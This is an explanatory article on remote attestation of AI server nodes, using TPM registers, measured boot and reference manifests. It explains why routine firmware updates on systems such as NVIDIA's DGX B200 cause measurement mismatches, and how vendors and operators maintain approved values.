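# Remote attestation of AI compute nodes whose legitimate configuration changes between boots

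## What remote attestation is and what an AI server contains

Remote attestation is a procedure by which a computer gives a distant party signed evidence of which firmware and software it started with. Firmware is the low-level software stored on a device that runs before, or beneath, the operating system. The distant party uses the evidence to check whether the computer started with the firmware and software it should have. Logging in and querying the operating system is not a reliable check, because an attacker who controls the operating system also controls its output. The evidence has to come from a component that the computer's ordinary software cannot rewrite.

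Attestation matters when someone is about to entrust a machine with something. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9334, gives the example of a manufacturer protecting a machine-learning model. A service releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only after the device has passed attestation. Data centres that rent out whole servers use attestation because a departing tenant may have had full control of the machine. NVIDIA's server-management software, NICo, runs the check when a machine first joins the pool and again when a tenant gives it back, according to NVIDIA's *measured boot attestation*. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium claimed in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* that a demonstration with NVIDIA showed how compromised infrastructure could affect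 a model and its reasoning. An NVIDIA spokesperson called the scenarios hypothetical and already known to the industry, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

### The example server

NVIDIA's DGX B200 is a convenient example of a compute node, meaning one server in an AI cluster, because NVIDIA publishes the firmware version of nearly every part. Two Intel Xeon processors start the machine and run the operating system. Eight B200 graphics processors (GPUs), the accelerators, do the arithmetic of training and running models, and two switch chips move data among them. Eight ConnectX-7 network cards connect the GPUs to those of other servers, at up to 400 gigabits per second each. Two BlueField-3 data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors, carry storage and management traffic. A baseboard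 management controller (BMC), a small computer with its own network port and web interface, manages the server even when the server is off. It stays available even when too many power supplies have failed for the server to boot.

Each of these parts runs its own firmware, and new versions arrive every few months. The table compares some entries in versions 26.03.1 and 26.07.1 of NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide*.

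| Part | Release 26.03.1 | Release 26.07.1 |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | 26.03.03 | 26.06.24 |
| System BIOS (the firmware that starts the main processors) | 1.7.8 | 1.8.0 |
| GPUs | 97.00.E4.00.1E | 97.00.FA.00.09 |
| Switch chips between the GPUs | 35.2014.4770 | 35.2014.5112 |
| Management controller of the GPU tray | 25.05-1-ga35 | 26.04-1-ga38 |
| Security chip of the GPU tray | 01.04.0046 | 01.04.0055 |
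| Programmable logic on the motherboard | 0.2.1.9 | 0.2.1.9 |

Six of the seven changed. NVIDIA's reasons for the newer release are routine and include a minor memory leak in the BMC and security updates for the GPU tray. The table is not complete. The guide also has entries for power supplies, solid-state drives and the chips that relay signals between parts, and NVIDIA's *Version 25.02.6*, the notes to an older release, gives separate versions for the ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 cards. The parts themselves can also change over a server's life. NVIDIA notes that the BMC in the newer DGX B300 sits on a replaceable module, so a repair can swap out the whole management computer.

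### Hashes, registers and quotes

A hash function turns an input of any length, such as a firmware image, into a short string of fixed length. The same input always produces the same string, and changing a single bit produces a string with no visible relation to the old one. For the functions in current use, such as SHA-256 with its 256-bit output, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A measurement is the hash of a piece of code or configuration, taken before the machine uses it.

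While the server starts, each component measures the next one before handing over control. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can then measure applications. Nothing earlier can measure the first component, called a root of trust, so the other checks depend on the assumption that it behaves correctly. Birkholz and colleagues mostly use the term for components that a manufacturer or similar party has to vouch for because the machine generates no evidence about them. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* describes separate roots of trust for measurement (the code that starts the measuring), storage (the protected registers) and reporting (the part that signs).

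On many servers, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores and signs the measurements. A TPM is a security component that is either a separate chip or a function built into another chip. It stores and signs whatever measurements other components send it, including false ones, without inspecting the server itself. The code that takes the first measurement therefore needs as much trust as the TPM does.

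A TPM has 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs), and no component can write a value into them directly. As Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, explain, components can only "extend" a register:

new PCR = H(old PCR ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". In a simplified boot, the server measures the genuine bootloader, with hash g, and then the genuine kernel, with hash k, into one register that starts at zero. The register takes two values after that.

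Step 1: P1 = H(0 ‖ g)
Step 2: P2 = H(P1 ‖ k)

Suppose an attacker has replaced the bootloader with a tampered one whose hash is b. The firmware is still genuine and measures the bootloader before running it, so the register already holds Q1 = H(0 ‖ b) when the attacker's code starts. That code can then send the TPM any measurement y.

Step 1: Q1 = H(0 ‖ b)
Step 2: Q2 = H(Q1 ‖ y)

To avoid detection, the attacker needs Q2 to equal P2, so it must find a y such that H(Q1 ‖ y) = H(P1 ‖ k). But Q1 and P1 differ, so these would be two different inputs with the same hash, which nobody knows how to find. Sending the genuine g after b does not help either, because the attacker can add to the record but cannot remove b from it. The result would be H(H(0 ‖ b) ‖ g), which is not P1.

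The registers return to their starting values when the server restarts. Lacko and Švenda cite attacks that exploit this by forcing certain types of TPM to reset without restarting the server, then feeding the TPM a clean set of measurements. With a discrete TPM chip, this typically requires physical access to the machine.

The rest of the evidence consists of a quote and an event log. A quote is a set of PCR values that the TPM signs together with a fresh random number from the verifier. On Google Cloud's virtual machines, as Google describes them, the TPM joins the register values in order of register number, hashes them into one digest, and signs that digest along with the random number. The event log lists the individual measurements and describes what each one refers to. The server's ordinary software keeps this log, so a verifier can't trust it on its own, but can recompute the PCR values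 from it and check whether they match the quote.

### One attestation from start to finish

RFC 9334 defines three roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, here the DGX B200. The verifier judges that evidence by comparing it with reference values (known-good measurements, also called golden values) under an attestation policy, which sets the rules for what is acceptable. The relying party acts on the verifier's judgement. In an AI cluster, this might be the scheduler that decides whether the server may receive a customer's job. The scheduler doesn't need to know any firmware hashes, only to receive a signed result from a verifier it trusts. One organisation can hold all three roles, and a company that runs its own cluster may well do so.

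Before the first check, the verifier has to identify the TPM. *Remote Attestation* (Wisehart, 2026) gives a practitioner's account of this enrolment. The manufacturer places an endorsement key in each TPM, with a certificate showing that the TPM is genuine. This key can decrypt but does not sign, so the TPM also holds an attestation key, which is used only to sign quotes. The verifier encrypts a secret with the public half of the endorsement key, and only the TPM with the private half can recover it. The TPM releases the secret only if it also holds the attestation key, so a correct reply establishes that both keys are in the same TPM. After that, each attestation runs as follows.

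1. The verifier sends the server a challenge, a random number that it has not used before.
2. Software on the server passes the number to the TPM and asks for a quote. The server sends back the quote and the event log.
3. The verifier checks the signature with the public half of the attestation key, and checks that the quote contains the number it has just sent. Without the number an attacker could reply with a quote recorded on a day when the machine was clean, and its signature would be perfectly valid.
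4. The verifier compares the register values, or the individual log entries once a replay has confirmed the log, with its reference values.
5. The verifier issues a result, and the relying party decides what to do about it.

Local policy determines what happens when a machine fails attestation. Birkholz and colleagues mention reduced access, removal from service and flagging for repair. Armada's *Hardware Attestation* documents a strict policy for a product that sets up rented servers. A machine that passes gets an identity certificate and moves to the "Ready" state, while one that fails stays untrusted and receives no work. Wisehart points out that withholding the certificate is useful because, in a network where every connection requires one, a server without it cannot connect to the rest of the system.

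The attestation result can reach the relying party in two ways. In what RFC 9334 calls the passport model, the server gets the signed result from the verifier and presents it to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the server sends its raw evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. According to Google Cloud, the background-check model lets the relying party choose the verifier and decide what evidence it wants, whereas the passport model requires the two sides to agree on a verifier beforehand.

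A TPM quote covers only what some component sent to that TPM. Most of the example server's firmware runs on the GPUs, the network cards and the BMC, which may need to supply their own evidence. RFC 9334 models such a machine as a composite device. Its example is a large router in which each slot produces evidence about itself and one main slot collects the evidence and passes it on. An AI server with eight GPUs is similar.

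### Measured boot and secure boot

The process described so far, in which components record measurements while the machine starts, is called measured boot. Many servers also run secure boot, which is easily confused with measured boot because both handle the same code at the same time. Secure boot (Lacko and Švenda also call it verified boot) checks the signature on each piece of code against a set of approved keys and blocks any code that fails, which usually halts the machine. Measured boot records what ran without blocking anything, and a verifier elsewhere decides whether the record is acceptable.

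Secure boot therefore acts earlier and needs no network, but it accepts any code with an acceptable signature, including an old version with a known vulnerability or a malicious driver that somebody got signed. Measured boot records exactly which code ran, so a verifier can reject a particular driver even though its signature is valid. Wisehart considers this wider coverage the main advantage of measured boot and its considerable complexity the drawback. Measured boot can also restrict a server that boots into the wrong state. The TPM can "seal" a disk key, releasing it only when chosen registers hold the expected values, so such a server cannot read its own disk.

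In measured boot, replaying the log can show that it is consistent with the registers, but not that every component measured what it should have. Lacko and Švenda built their tool because, they argue, no scalable and reliable method existed for checking whether the measurements were complete. Both mechanisms cover only the boot process, so a later attack on the running kernel leaves the boot measurements unchanged.

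### Equal or not equal

The comparison step checks only whether two hashes are equal. The slightest change to the measured data produces an unrelated hash, which makes the registers hard to forge but also means the comparison can't show how small a change was. When the example server moves from release 26.03.1 to release 26.07.1, its BIOS gets a new hash, just as it would if an intruder planted code in it. A verifier that holds only the old reference value finds a mismatch in both cases and can't distinguish them.

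Checking the version number instead doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can write malicious firmware that reports any version. RFC 9334 allows reference values for "any sort of comparison", which might include a minimum version, but such a check is only as trustworthy as the component that reports the number.

Google Cloud says that register values can be an unstable basis for policy because updates, or even a change in the order of measurements, can alter them. It advises choosing more stable registers, such as PCR 0 and PCR 7, which on most machines cover the core firmware and the secure boot settings. But on the example server, one routine update can change both registers, since release 26.07.1 includes a new BIOS and also updates the secure boot keys to add a newer one from Microsoft.

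Updates also take time. NVIDIA estimates about 85 minutes for the motherboard side when its parts update one after another, and nearly 11 minutes for the GPU tray. If an update stops partway, the BMC, the BIOS and the GPU tray alone can be in any of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of old and new, all genuine NVIDIA firmware. An operator who rejects every unfamiliar value will pull healthy servers out of service after each release. If staff instead get used to accepting mismatches, an attacker can wait for the next update, when staff will accept the mismatch that tampering causes.

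## What is measured at boot, and why some measurements change

When a measurement doesn't match its reference value, the register it went into is the first clue to the cause, because a BIOS update, a USB stick that a technician left in the server and a modified kernel usually affect different registers. Most servers start with firmware that follows UEFI, a standard interface between firmware and operating systems. For this firmware, the *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) sets out what to measure and which register to use. It is published by the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), the industry consortium that writes the TPM standards.

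PCRs 0 to 7 belong to the platform firmware and PCRs 8 to 15 to the operating system, according to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*. TianoCore maintains EDK II, the open-source code on which many vendors base their UEFI firmware. An even-numbered register normally holds measurements of code, and the odd-numbered register after it holds measurements of that code's settings. The IETF's *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* explains that separate registers let one kind of object change without altering the hash for another.

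### A Dell server's boot log

NVIDIA's documentation for NICo describes the boot log of a Dell server register by register. The server had booted scout, the small Linux image NICo uses to run its checks, so the operating-system entries come from scout and would differ under a tenant's own system. NVIDIA also warns that platforms compose their registers differently, so the DGX B200's log may not match the Dell server's entry for entry.

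PCR 0 covers the firmware code in the motherboard's flash memory. Its entries include the contents and version of the code that starts measurement, several blocks of UEFI firmware, and data from an early stage of building the tables that describe the hardware to the operating system.

Firmware settings go to PCR 1. In the Dell log these include flags for memory encryption, a table of devices, and boot entries such as Boot0001 and Boot0004, which each describe something the server can start from. The BootOrder variable, also in PCR 1, gives the order in which the firmware tries these entries.

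PCR 2 covers device driver images, which are small programs the firmware runs to operate network cards, storage controllers and similar parts before the operating system takes over. Some come with the motherboard firmware, and others are stored on the card itself, in a memory chip called an option ROM. The Dell log lists 29 of these images and identifies most by length, load address and device path, without a readable file name. An administrator who finds an unfamiliar hash may therefore have to work out which card it came from.

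The firmware measures the programs it launches on the way to the operating system, including any boot loader, into PCR 4. The Dell server ran Dell's System_Services.efi utility and then scout.efi, and the log also has an entry for each call and return. PCR 5 records the firmware's handoff to the operating system.

PCR 7 holds the Secure Boot state, which consists of an on/off switch and four variables: the platform key, the list of approved signers and hashes (db), the list of forbidden ones (dbx), and the keys that may authorise changes to both lists. On the Dell server the switch was at zero (off), and a further entry shows that protection against devices reading and writing memory directly was also off. A verifier that adopted this boot as its reference would keep accepting the server with Secure Boot off and would raise an alarm if somebody turned it on.

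Scout packs the kernel, the initial disk image and the command line into one file, called a unified kernel image. The initial disk image is a small file system that the kernel loads into memory to find its real disk, and the command line is a string of kernel options, some of which can disable security features. All three are measured into PCR 11, and the log has a separate entry for each. The firmware has already measured the whole file as a program in PCR 4, so a new kernel changes both registers. PCR 8 holds only the name scout.efi, PCR 9 holds load options and a tag for the initial disk image, and PCR 10 holds a one-letter marker. For servers that use GRUB, a common Linux boot loader, the IETF's table places the loader's measurements of the operating system in PCR 8 and of its configuration in PCR 9.

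That leaves PCR 3 and PCR 6, which contain only a separator, a fixed marker that the firmware adds to each of the first eight registers before the operating system starts. Both registers therefore have the same value, as they would on any other server where they contain only the separator. This value is stable between boots but carries almost no information about the machine.

Dasharo, an open-source firmware distribution, runs coreboot before EDK II, and coreboot's developers interpreted the register assignments in their own way. Coreboot measures its own code into PCR 2 and its changeable data into PCR 3. Checking only PCR 0 and PCR 7, which works on most machines, would miss much of the firmware code on such a server.

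### Three classes of measurement

Some measurements are the same on every healthy server of the same model running the same software release, so the vendor can publish each value once. Firmware code is the clearest example. According to Intel's documentation for its attestation software, PCR 0 depends only on the BIOS version. However, on servers with Intel Boot Guard, which makes the processor check the first firmware code, PCR 0 also reflects the Boot Guard configuration.

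Other measurements stay the same from boot to boot on one machine but differ between neighbouring servers, because the servers have different cards or settings, so only the owner can record them. The remaining measurements can change at any boot, even when nobody has altered the software or hardware.

| Boot-time state | Register in the Dell log | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware code in flash | 0 | Fixed for a software release |
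| Firmware settings and device table | 1 | Fixed for one machine |
| Boot order and boot entries | 1 | Liable to change at any boot |
| Device driver images | 2 | Each image fixed for a release, the set of images fixed for one machine |
| Boot loader | 4 | Fixed for a software release |
| Boot attempts and menus | 4 | Liable to change at any boot |
| Secure Boot keys | 7 | Fixed for a release if the owner keeps the vendor's keys, otherwise fixed for one machine or site |
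| Kernel, initial disk image, command line | 11 | Fixed for a release of the operating-system image |

The classes describe individual measurements, and one register can contain measurements from more than one class. A register's final value depends on every entry, so it changes if any entry changes. For example, even if the boot loader measured into PCR 4 is identical to the one the vendor shipped, the register's value changes if the server first tried another boot option and failed.

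Sources disagree about whether PCR 1 includes a server's serial number. The UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, a list that Linux developers maintain, describes PCR 1 as typically containing serial and model numbers, which would make its value unique to each server. But according to ZEDEDA, a company that manages remote computers, the TCG specification leaves serial numbers out of the hardware inventory measured into PCR 1. TianoCore's *Checklist for Platform Developers* also tells firmware developers not to record them. Both accounts can be right about different servers, since ZEDEDA adds that some manufacturers do not follow the specification strictly. According to the systemd project, its boot loader, systemd-boot, also measures parts of the hardware inventory into PCR 1, in addition to the firmware. An operator therefore can't assume that two apparently identical servers have the same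 PCR 1 value.

### What NVIDIA publishes and what it leaves out

NVIDIA's tables for its switch tray show which measurements have published reference values. The switch tray is a rack unit that holds the chips connecting GPUs in different servers, and it has its own small computer. The tables do not cover the DGX B200's main processors or its ConnectX and BlueField cards, but they allow a test of the three classes on a real product.

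The computer in the switch tray has an ordinary server-grade processor and a separate TPM chip. According to *TPM Reference Measurements*, NVIDIA publishes only PCR values that stay the same across hardware instances and system configurations, as those of PCR 0 and PCR 7 do. NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025) marks PCRs 1 to 6 as having no reference.

Omitting PCR 1 fits the classes, since it records settings, which belong to one machine. Omitting PCR 4 is more surprising, because on this product it covers the boot loaders, which are the same for everyone on a given release. NVIDIA does not explain each omission, but the likely reason is that PCR 4 also records boot attempts. PCR 2 also holds code, and the IETF describes it as the register for an environment that the user can alter, typically by adding cards. PCR 7 has a reference even though Secure Boot keys can differ between owners. Few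 customers would have a reason to install their own keys on a switch tray, but a company that signs its own kernels may well do so on its servers.

The second table, in NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*, covers external roots of trust (eRoTs). An eRoT is a security chip that protects another component and reports measurements of that component's firmware and its own. The table applies to switch trays with eRoT firmware version 01.04.0009.0000 or later. In these trays, eRoTs protect the programmable logic chip, BMC, switch chips and x86 processor. Each eRoT returns 64 measurements. NVIDIA publishes reference values for 28 of them, and 24 are reserved, deprecated or unused.

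The other 12 contain information but have no reference. Three are specific to one device or its position: the serial number, the chip's number within the tray, and the details of a debug token, which include the serial number. Two record which copy of the firmware started in the current boot and whether it started properly. The last seven are version numbers and build dates. They change only when the firmware does, so instability can't be the reason for leaving them out, but they add little because the reference already includes the firmware's hash. NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore every measurement without a reference.

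An eRoT reports each value separately, so NVIDIA can drop the serial number and keep the firmware hash. A PCR combines its measurements into one value. If one of them is a serial number, that value can't serve as a shared reference, and a verifier has to use the event log to separate the serial number from the measurements that matter.

One change in the eRoT table does not fit any of the three classes. Both the eRoT and the component it protects keep two copies of their firmware, in an active slot and an inactive one. An update overwrites the inactive slot, the component starts from it, and a background process then copies the new firmware into the other slot, which can take a few minutes. Until the copy finishes, the active slot matches the new release and the inactive slot matches the old one, so a verifier finds a mismatch against the references for both releases, although all of the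 firmware is genuine. The same query succeeds after the copy finishes, without another boot. NVIDIA's references describe the state after the copy has finished, so a verifier needs to wait after an update before it treats such a mismatch as serious.

### What changes a measurement

Updates are the most obvious cause of changed measurements, and they include more than firmware releases. According to Dasharo's documentation, boot loaders and operating-system components can update the Secure Boot lists on their own. Routine patches can therefore add an entry to the list of forbidden software, which changes PCR 7. The values tend to settle after a reboot.

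PCR 7 generally changes less often than PCR 4 because it records the keys and settings used to check the boot loader. A new boot loader signed with the same key changes PCR 4 but may not change PCR 7. PCR 7 is therefore convenient for a verifier that trusts the signer, but the verifier can't tell from it which of the signer's releases the server started.

Microcode is a set of corrections to the processor's own instructions, which the firmware loads early in the boot. ZEDEDA, following the TCG specification, lists it under PCR 1, while *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, a 2026 Unmitigated Risk essay by an engineer who has deployed measured boot at scale, lists it under PCR 0. A server's event log shows which register that server uses. Either way, a microcode patch can cause a mismatch in a register that an administrator associates with something else.

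Swapping parts usually changes several log entries at once. Dasharo's documentation gives the example of an administrator disabling one device. The setting changes, the device's option ROM no longer runs and so disappears from the log, and the boot entries that referred to the device may also be removed, which alters BootOrder. On EDK II, this affects both PCR 1 and PCR 2. A network card that fails to respond at startup could have much the same effect, so a fault in any one of the DGX B200's ten network cards could make the whole server look modified.

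According to ZEDEDA, the most common cause of a change in PCR 1 is a new boot order, often because somebody has inserted or removed a bootable device. If a technician plugs in a USB stick and the firmware adds it to the boot list, PCR 1 will be different at the next boot, even if nobody has opened the firmware settings. Whether removing the stick restores the old value depends on how the firmware rebuilds the list.

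Opening the firmware setup menu can change a server's PCR values for that boot, even if the administrator changes no settings. On firmware that follows the relevant option in the TCG specification, entering the setup program adds an entry to PCR 1. In Dasharo's firmware, the setup and boot menus are programs, and opening one adds its hash to PCR 4. A verifier that sees only the final PCR values cannot distinguish such a boot from one in which an unknown program ran.

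Measurements can change without human action in two ways. On its first boot, Dasharo firmware initialises its own variables, and Secure Boot starts on before switching to its default of off. The first and second boot logs therefore differ even on an untouched machine, so reference values taken from the first boot won't match the second. Hardware faults can also change the registers. If an error occurs while the platform is initialising, under the specification the firmware extends a special error value into the registers so that they don't match any healthy boot.

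### Measurements in a different order

The extend operation makes the order of measurements matter. A toy version of the hash shows why. Let a register hold a number from 0 to 99, starting at 0, and let each new measurement m change the old value P as follows:

new P = (3 × P + m) mod 100

Here "mod 100" means keeping the last two digits. Suppose that driver A has the measurement 12 and driver B has the measurement 45.

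A then B: (3 × 0 + 12) mod 100 = 12, and then (3 × 12 + 45) mod 100 = 81
B then A: (3 × 0 + 45) mod 100 = 45, and then (3 × 45 + 12) mod 100 = 47

The server has run the same two drivers in both cases, but the register ends at 81 in one and 47 in the other. A real hash function's result also depends on the order, but nobody can work backwards from it. Each pair of drivers that can load in either order doubles the number of legitimate values. If the Dell server's 29 drivers included ten such pairs, PCR 2 would have 2^10 = 1,024 legitimate values.

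It is less clear how often this happens before the operating system starts. Unmitigated Risk reports that the order in which drivers initialise and devices respond can differ between boots, even with identical software and hardware. As support, the essay cites a remark that operating-system boot code is usually non-deterministic and may never have a single known-good PCR value. It attributes the remark to the TCG's specification. The remark appears in an appendix to the IETF document on network devices, published in December 2024, and refers to "operating system code", without the word "boot".

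The same document describes the BIOS, boot loader and kernel, which run early in startup, as essentially single-threaded code that runs once, in a known sequence, so the vendor should be able to give one good value for each register. Its remark about non-determinism applies to measurements made after the operating system has started, such as those of Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which records files as programs use them. The order of these measurements depends on which of many programs runs first, so a verifier has to check entries one by one.

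Dasharo's documentation attributes changes in the order of firmware events to the TPM version, the user's menu choices and failed boot attempts, all of which an operator can identify afterwards. Unmitigated Risk gives no figures for truly random reordering, so it is better to test for it on one's own machines than to assume that it happens on servers in general. NVIDIA advises NICo users to do much the same by studying how each register has behaved in past reports before deciding which to monitor.

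### Counting the combinations

Even without random variation, a fleet can have many legitimate states. Unmitigated Risk gives the example of a single server model with 3 firmware versions, 2 boot loaders, 4 kernels and 3 initial disk images in use.

3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 combinations

Five server models bring the total to 5 × 72 = 360. Using two kernel command lines across the fleet would double it to 720, and according to the essay, the number is effectively unbounded once boot parameters vary freely.

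These figures assume that any version of one component can occur with any version of the others. An operator who approves only a few tested combinations will have fewer, although a server can still pass through an unapproved combination during an update. The count also depends on what the verifier compares. If each component had its own register, the verifier would need only 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 reference values for one model. For five models it would need 5 × 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 24, because all five use the same boot loaders, kernels and disk images.

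The number of valid values multiplies when several components are measured into one register, or several registers are combined into one digest. In the Dell log the kernel and the initial disk image share PCR 11, so 4 kernels and 3 disk images give that register 12 possible values. A verifier that compares only one digest over all the registers has to recognise all 360 combinations. Measurements specific to each machine increase the number further. If PCR 1 differs on each of 1,000 servers, the verifier needs 1,000 reference values for that register, whatever software the servers run.

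### Code that nobody measures

Changes to an unmeasured region can't cause a mismatch, whether the owner or an attacker makes them. According to the IETF document, the TCG rules for UEFI firmware aim to avoid such gaps by measuring all code that runs during startup, along with settings that affect security. But those rules apply to the code that starts the main processors. NVIDIA says that measured boot in NICo isn't suitable for monitoring firmware outside UEFI, and that its DPUs don't support it because they have no TPM.

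An operator can also create a gap by removing a register from the policy, which is the easiest way to stop the false alarms it causes. Any tampering that affects only that register then goes unnoticed. A policy limited to PCR 0 and PCR 7, like NVIDIA's reference for the switch tray, relies on Secure Boot to stop a malicious boot loader, but an old loader with a valid signature would still pass.

Gaps can also occur inside the firmware, where they are harder to find because the verifier has no sign of them. *BootKeeper* (Chevalier, Cristalli and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier attack by John Butterworth and colleagues, a 51-byte patch to the first code that takes measurements. The patched code sent the TPM the measurement of the genuine BIOS while the server ran a modified one. The attack worked because some vendors did not measure that first piece of code, so on those machines the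 registers would have matched the vendor's reference exactly.

BootKeeper was a tool for finding such problems in a firmware image before installation. It analysed the code without running it, and checked that the image used a genuine hash function, that nothing could alter the hash between its calculation and its transfer to the TPM, and that all the code the first measuring stage could reach lay inside the memory regions that stage hashed.

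The tool first traced the possible paths through the firmware to find the instructions that write to the TPM, which has a known memory address on these machines. From each instruction, it worked backwards to the code that calculated the value being written, and compared the structure of that code with known implementations of SHA-1, the hash function that older TPMs used. Then it mapped the code that the first stage could reach and checked whether every block was inside the measured regions. If any block was outside them, the measurement was incomplete.

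Chevalier and colleagues tested BootKeeper on two open-source firmware projects, SeaBIOS and EDK II, and on a malicious image they had built, compiling each with five compiler settings. BootKeeper found the code that writes to the TPM in 12 of the 15 cases. One of the three failures was a SeaBIOS version that did not compile, and the other two were EDK II images with little or no optimisation, where the analysis ran past its ten-minute limit or missed the code. In the malicious image, BootKeeper detected a fake hash function, a hash overwritten before it reached the TPM, and functions hidden in an unmeasured area. A complete analysis took less than two minutes.

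These results show that the method can work, but they are limited evidence about the firmware in commercial servers. The team tested no closed-source image from a server manufacturer and wrote the attacks itself. BootKeeper also relied on a map of the program that can be wrong. If the map includes code that never runs, the tool can reject a sound image. If it misses a jump whose destination is known only when the firmware runs, malicious code at that destination can escape the check. Deliberately obscured code also defeats the tool, although the team suggested treating such code at this stage as a warning sign.

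Newer hardware solves part of the problem. On Intel platforms with Boot Guard, the processor checks and measures the initial firmware block before any of it runs, so a patch like Butterworth's can't supply its own measurement. However, Chevalier and colleagues already knew of attacks on Boot Guard, and the feature covers only the first block. Whether the rest is fully measured depends on the firmware's developers.

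Under TianoCore's checklist, those developers should report all firmware volumes (sections of the flash memory that hold code) so that the firmware can measure them, separately measure any component from outside those volumes, and never modify a loaded component before measuring it. The checklist gives customers no way to check that a vendor has followed these rules, and Lacko and Švenda built TPMSpy to fill that gap.

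Ordinary build settings in current firmware can also leave gaps in the measurements. A TPM can keep several sets of registers, called banks, one for each hash function. In Dasharo's firmware, EDK II normally fills every active bank, but coreboot fills only those its developers selected at build time. Recent versions of coreboot fill the SHA-1 and SHA-256 banks by default, and older versions fill only one bank. If an owner also activates the SHA-384 bank, it will contain measurements of the later boot stages but none from coreboot. A verifier that requests a quote from that bank will get a valid signature and stable values, but those values will not change if someone modifies coreboot.

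## Lists of approved values and how they are kept current

The simplest attestation policy is a list of approved register values. The verifier compares each register in the quote with its expected value and rejects the server if any value differs. ZEDEDA uses this exact matching on computers that run its operating system, EVE-OS. The company's service holds a template of expected values for each device. The quote always covers PCRs 0 to 15, and every register in the template must match.

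Exact matching needs little software. RFC 9683, the IETF document on network devices, lets a verifier skip the event log if the register holds a known-good value. Unmitigated Risk describes exact matching as the strongest check when the reference values are correct, but practical only for enclaves, which are isolated programs whose single image always gives the same measurement. An AI server is a much harder case because it has many images from several vendors.

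RFC 9683 sorts software configurations into known good, known bad and unknown. A new BIOS release is unknown until somebody adds its values to the list. How well exact matching works therefore depends on who adds values, how soon they do it, and whether anyone removes the old ones.

### Manifests from the vendor

The company that builds a firmware image can easily calculate its hash and publish it in a signed file called a reference manifest. The Trusted Computing Group's format, the Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM), contains information about a software release and a hash for each file or other object that a verifier might check. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) specifies CoRIM, a more compact format that the IETF is developing. The specification is still a draft, in the working group's last round of comments.

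A CoRIM manifest has an identifier and at least one "tag", a block of machine-readable data. Some tags describe hardware and firmware modules, others describe software packages, and a tag list shows which tags are active. The vendor can add a validity period, pointers to related manifests and the names of the organisations responsible. For the example server's BIOS, a manifest might give the vendor, model, version number (1.8.0) and image hash.

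The verifier first checks the manifest's signature, then finds the entries for the same component as the evidence and compares the measurements. If they match, the verifier notes that the manufacturer's values support the server's evidence. If they don't, the verifier adds nothing to the server's record based on those values, and the attestation policy determines what happens next.

A vendor that wants to approve two releases of a component writes a separate entry for each. The draft also has a shorter notation for registers, in which one entry can list several acceptable digests per register and every combination of them is accepted. Two digests for each of three registers would give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 accepted states, even if the vendor had tested only two of them, whereas separate entries would accept only those two.

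Manifests can also contain a minimum security version number. Vendors typically raise a component's security version only when they fix a security flaw, so most feature releases don't change it. If the minimum is 5, a verifier accepts releases with security version 5 or higher and treats lower ones as unsafe. The vendor therefore doesn't have to list every release.

RFC 9683 requires software suppliers to make signed reference values available, but the IETF published it as an informational document, not a standard. It covers only network equipment such as routers, switches and firewalls. It also excludes devices that the customer assembles from several vendors' hardware and software, as some cluster owners do with their servers.

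Under RFC 9683, a vendor can ship the manifest on the device itself, so that a verifier without internet access can get it. The signature prevents an attacker from editing the manifest, but a compromised device could present an old one whose signature is still valid. The verifier can also get manifests directly from the manufacturer, from a third party, or from a system that the owner considers good. Manifests from these sources may differ from one another or from the evidence, for example because an administrator has added a Secure Boot key. The IETF therefore requires every verifier to have a policy for discrepancies, but lets the owner decide what the policy contains.

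Most server manufacturers do not publish reference values, according to an April 2026 Unmitigated Risk essay that gives no survey figures. Its author argues that signed measurements from Dell, HP, Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel would do more than any other change to make boot measurements verifiable. Outsiders can't easily work out the values themselves. Intel shares the method behind some Boot Guard measurements only under a non-disclosure agreement, and the essay reports that Dell adds configuration data to PCR 6 in an undocumented format. However, PCR 6 held only a separator on the Dell server in NVIDIA's documentation.

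Vendors can supply signed records when they choose to. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Boyens, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology built with Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and others. Each vendor stored a record in the device that linked the device's identity to its components and other attributes. Customers could confirm where the record came from and compare it with the machine. The devices included a Dell PowerEdge and an HPE ProLiant server. A factory record goes out of date when a technician replaces a part, but Boyens and colleagues list IT departments among those who could create new ones.

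If a verifier relies on manifests, anyone who steals the vendor's signing key can approve malicious firmware. Unmitigated Risk proposes a public log of reference values, where outsiders could notice a manifest that the vendor never meant to issue. Google keeps such a log for the factory images of its Pixel phones, but the essay's author knows of none operating at scale for server measurements.

### The first boot as the reference

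Without vendor manifests, an operator can record the values of a machine it believes to be clean and use them as the reference. This is called trust on first use, and attestation in NVIDIA Infra Controller (NICo) is built around it. Before the first check, an administrator installs the certificate of the authority that vouches for the server's TPM. NVIDIA deliberately left this step manual so that a person checks that the certificate comes from a reputable source.

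1. The server boots the scout image, and scout sends NICo a report that contains the PCR values.
2. NICo looks for the server's profile, which consists of the system vendor, the product name and the BIOS version. If there is no such profile, it creates one.
3. NICo compares the report with the profile's bundles. A bundle is a set of approved register values, and one profile can have several. If a bundle matches, the server passes.
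4. If no bundle matches, NICo checks whether an administrator has approved this machine, or every machine at the site, in advance. Failing that, it checks for an approval of the profile. If it finds either, it turns the report into a new bundle and the server passes.
5. Otherwise the server fails, and scout tries again once a minute for up to ten years.

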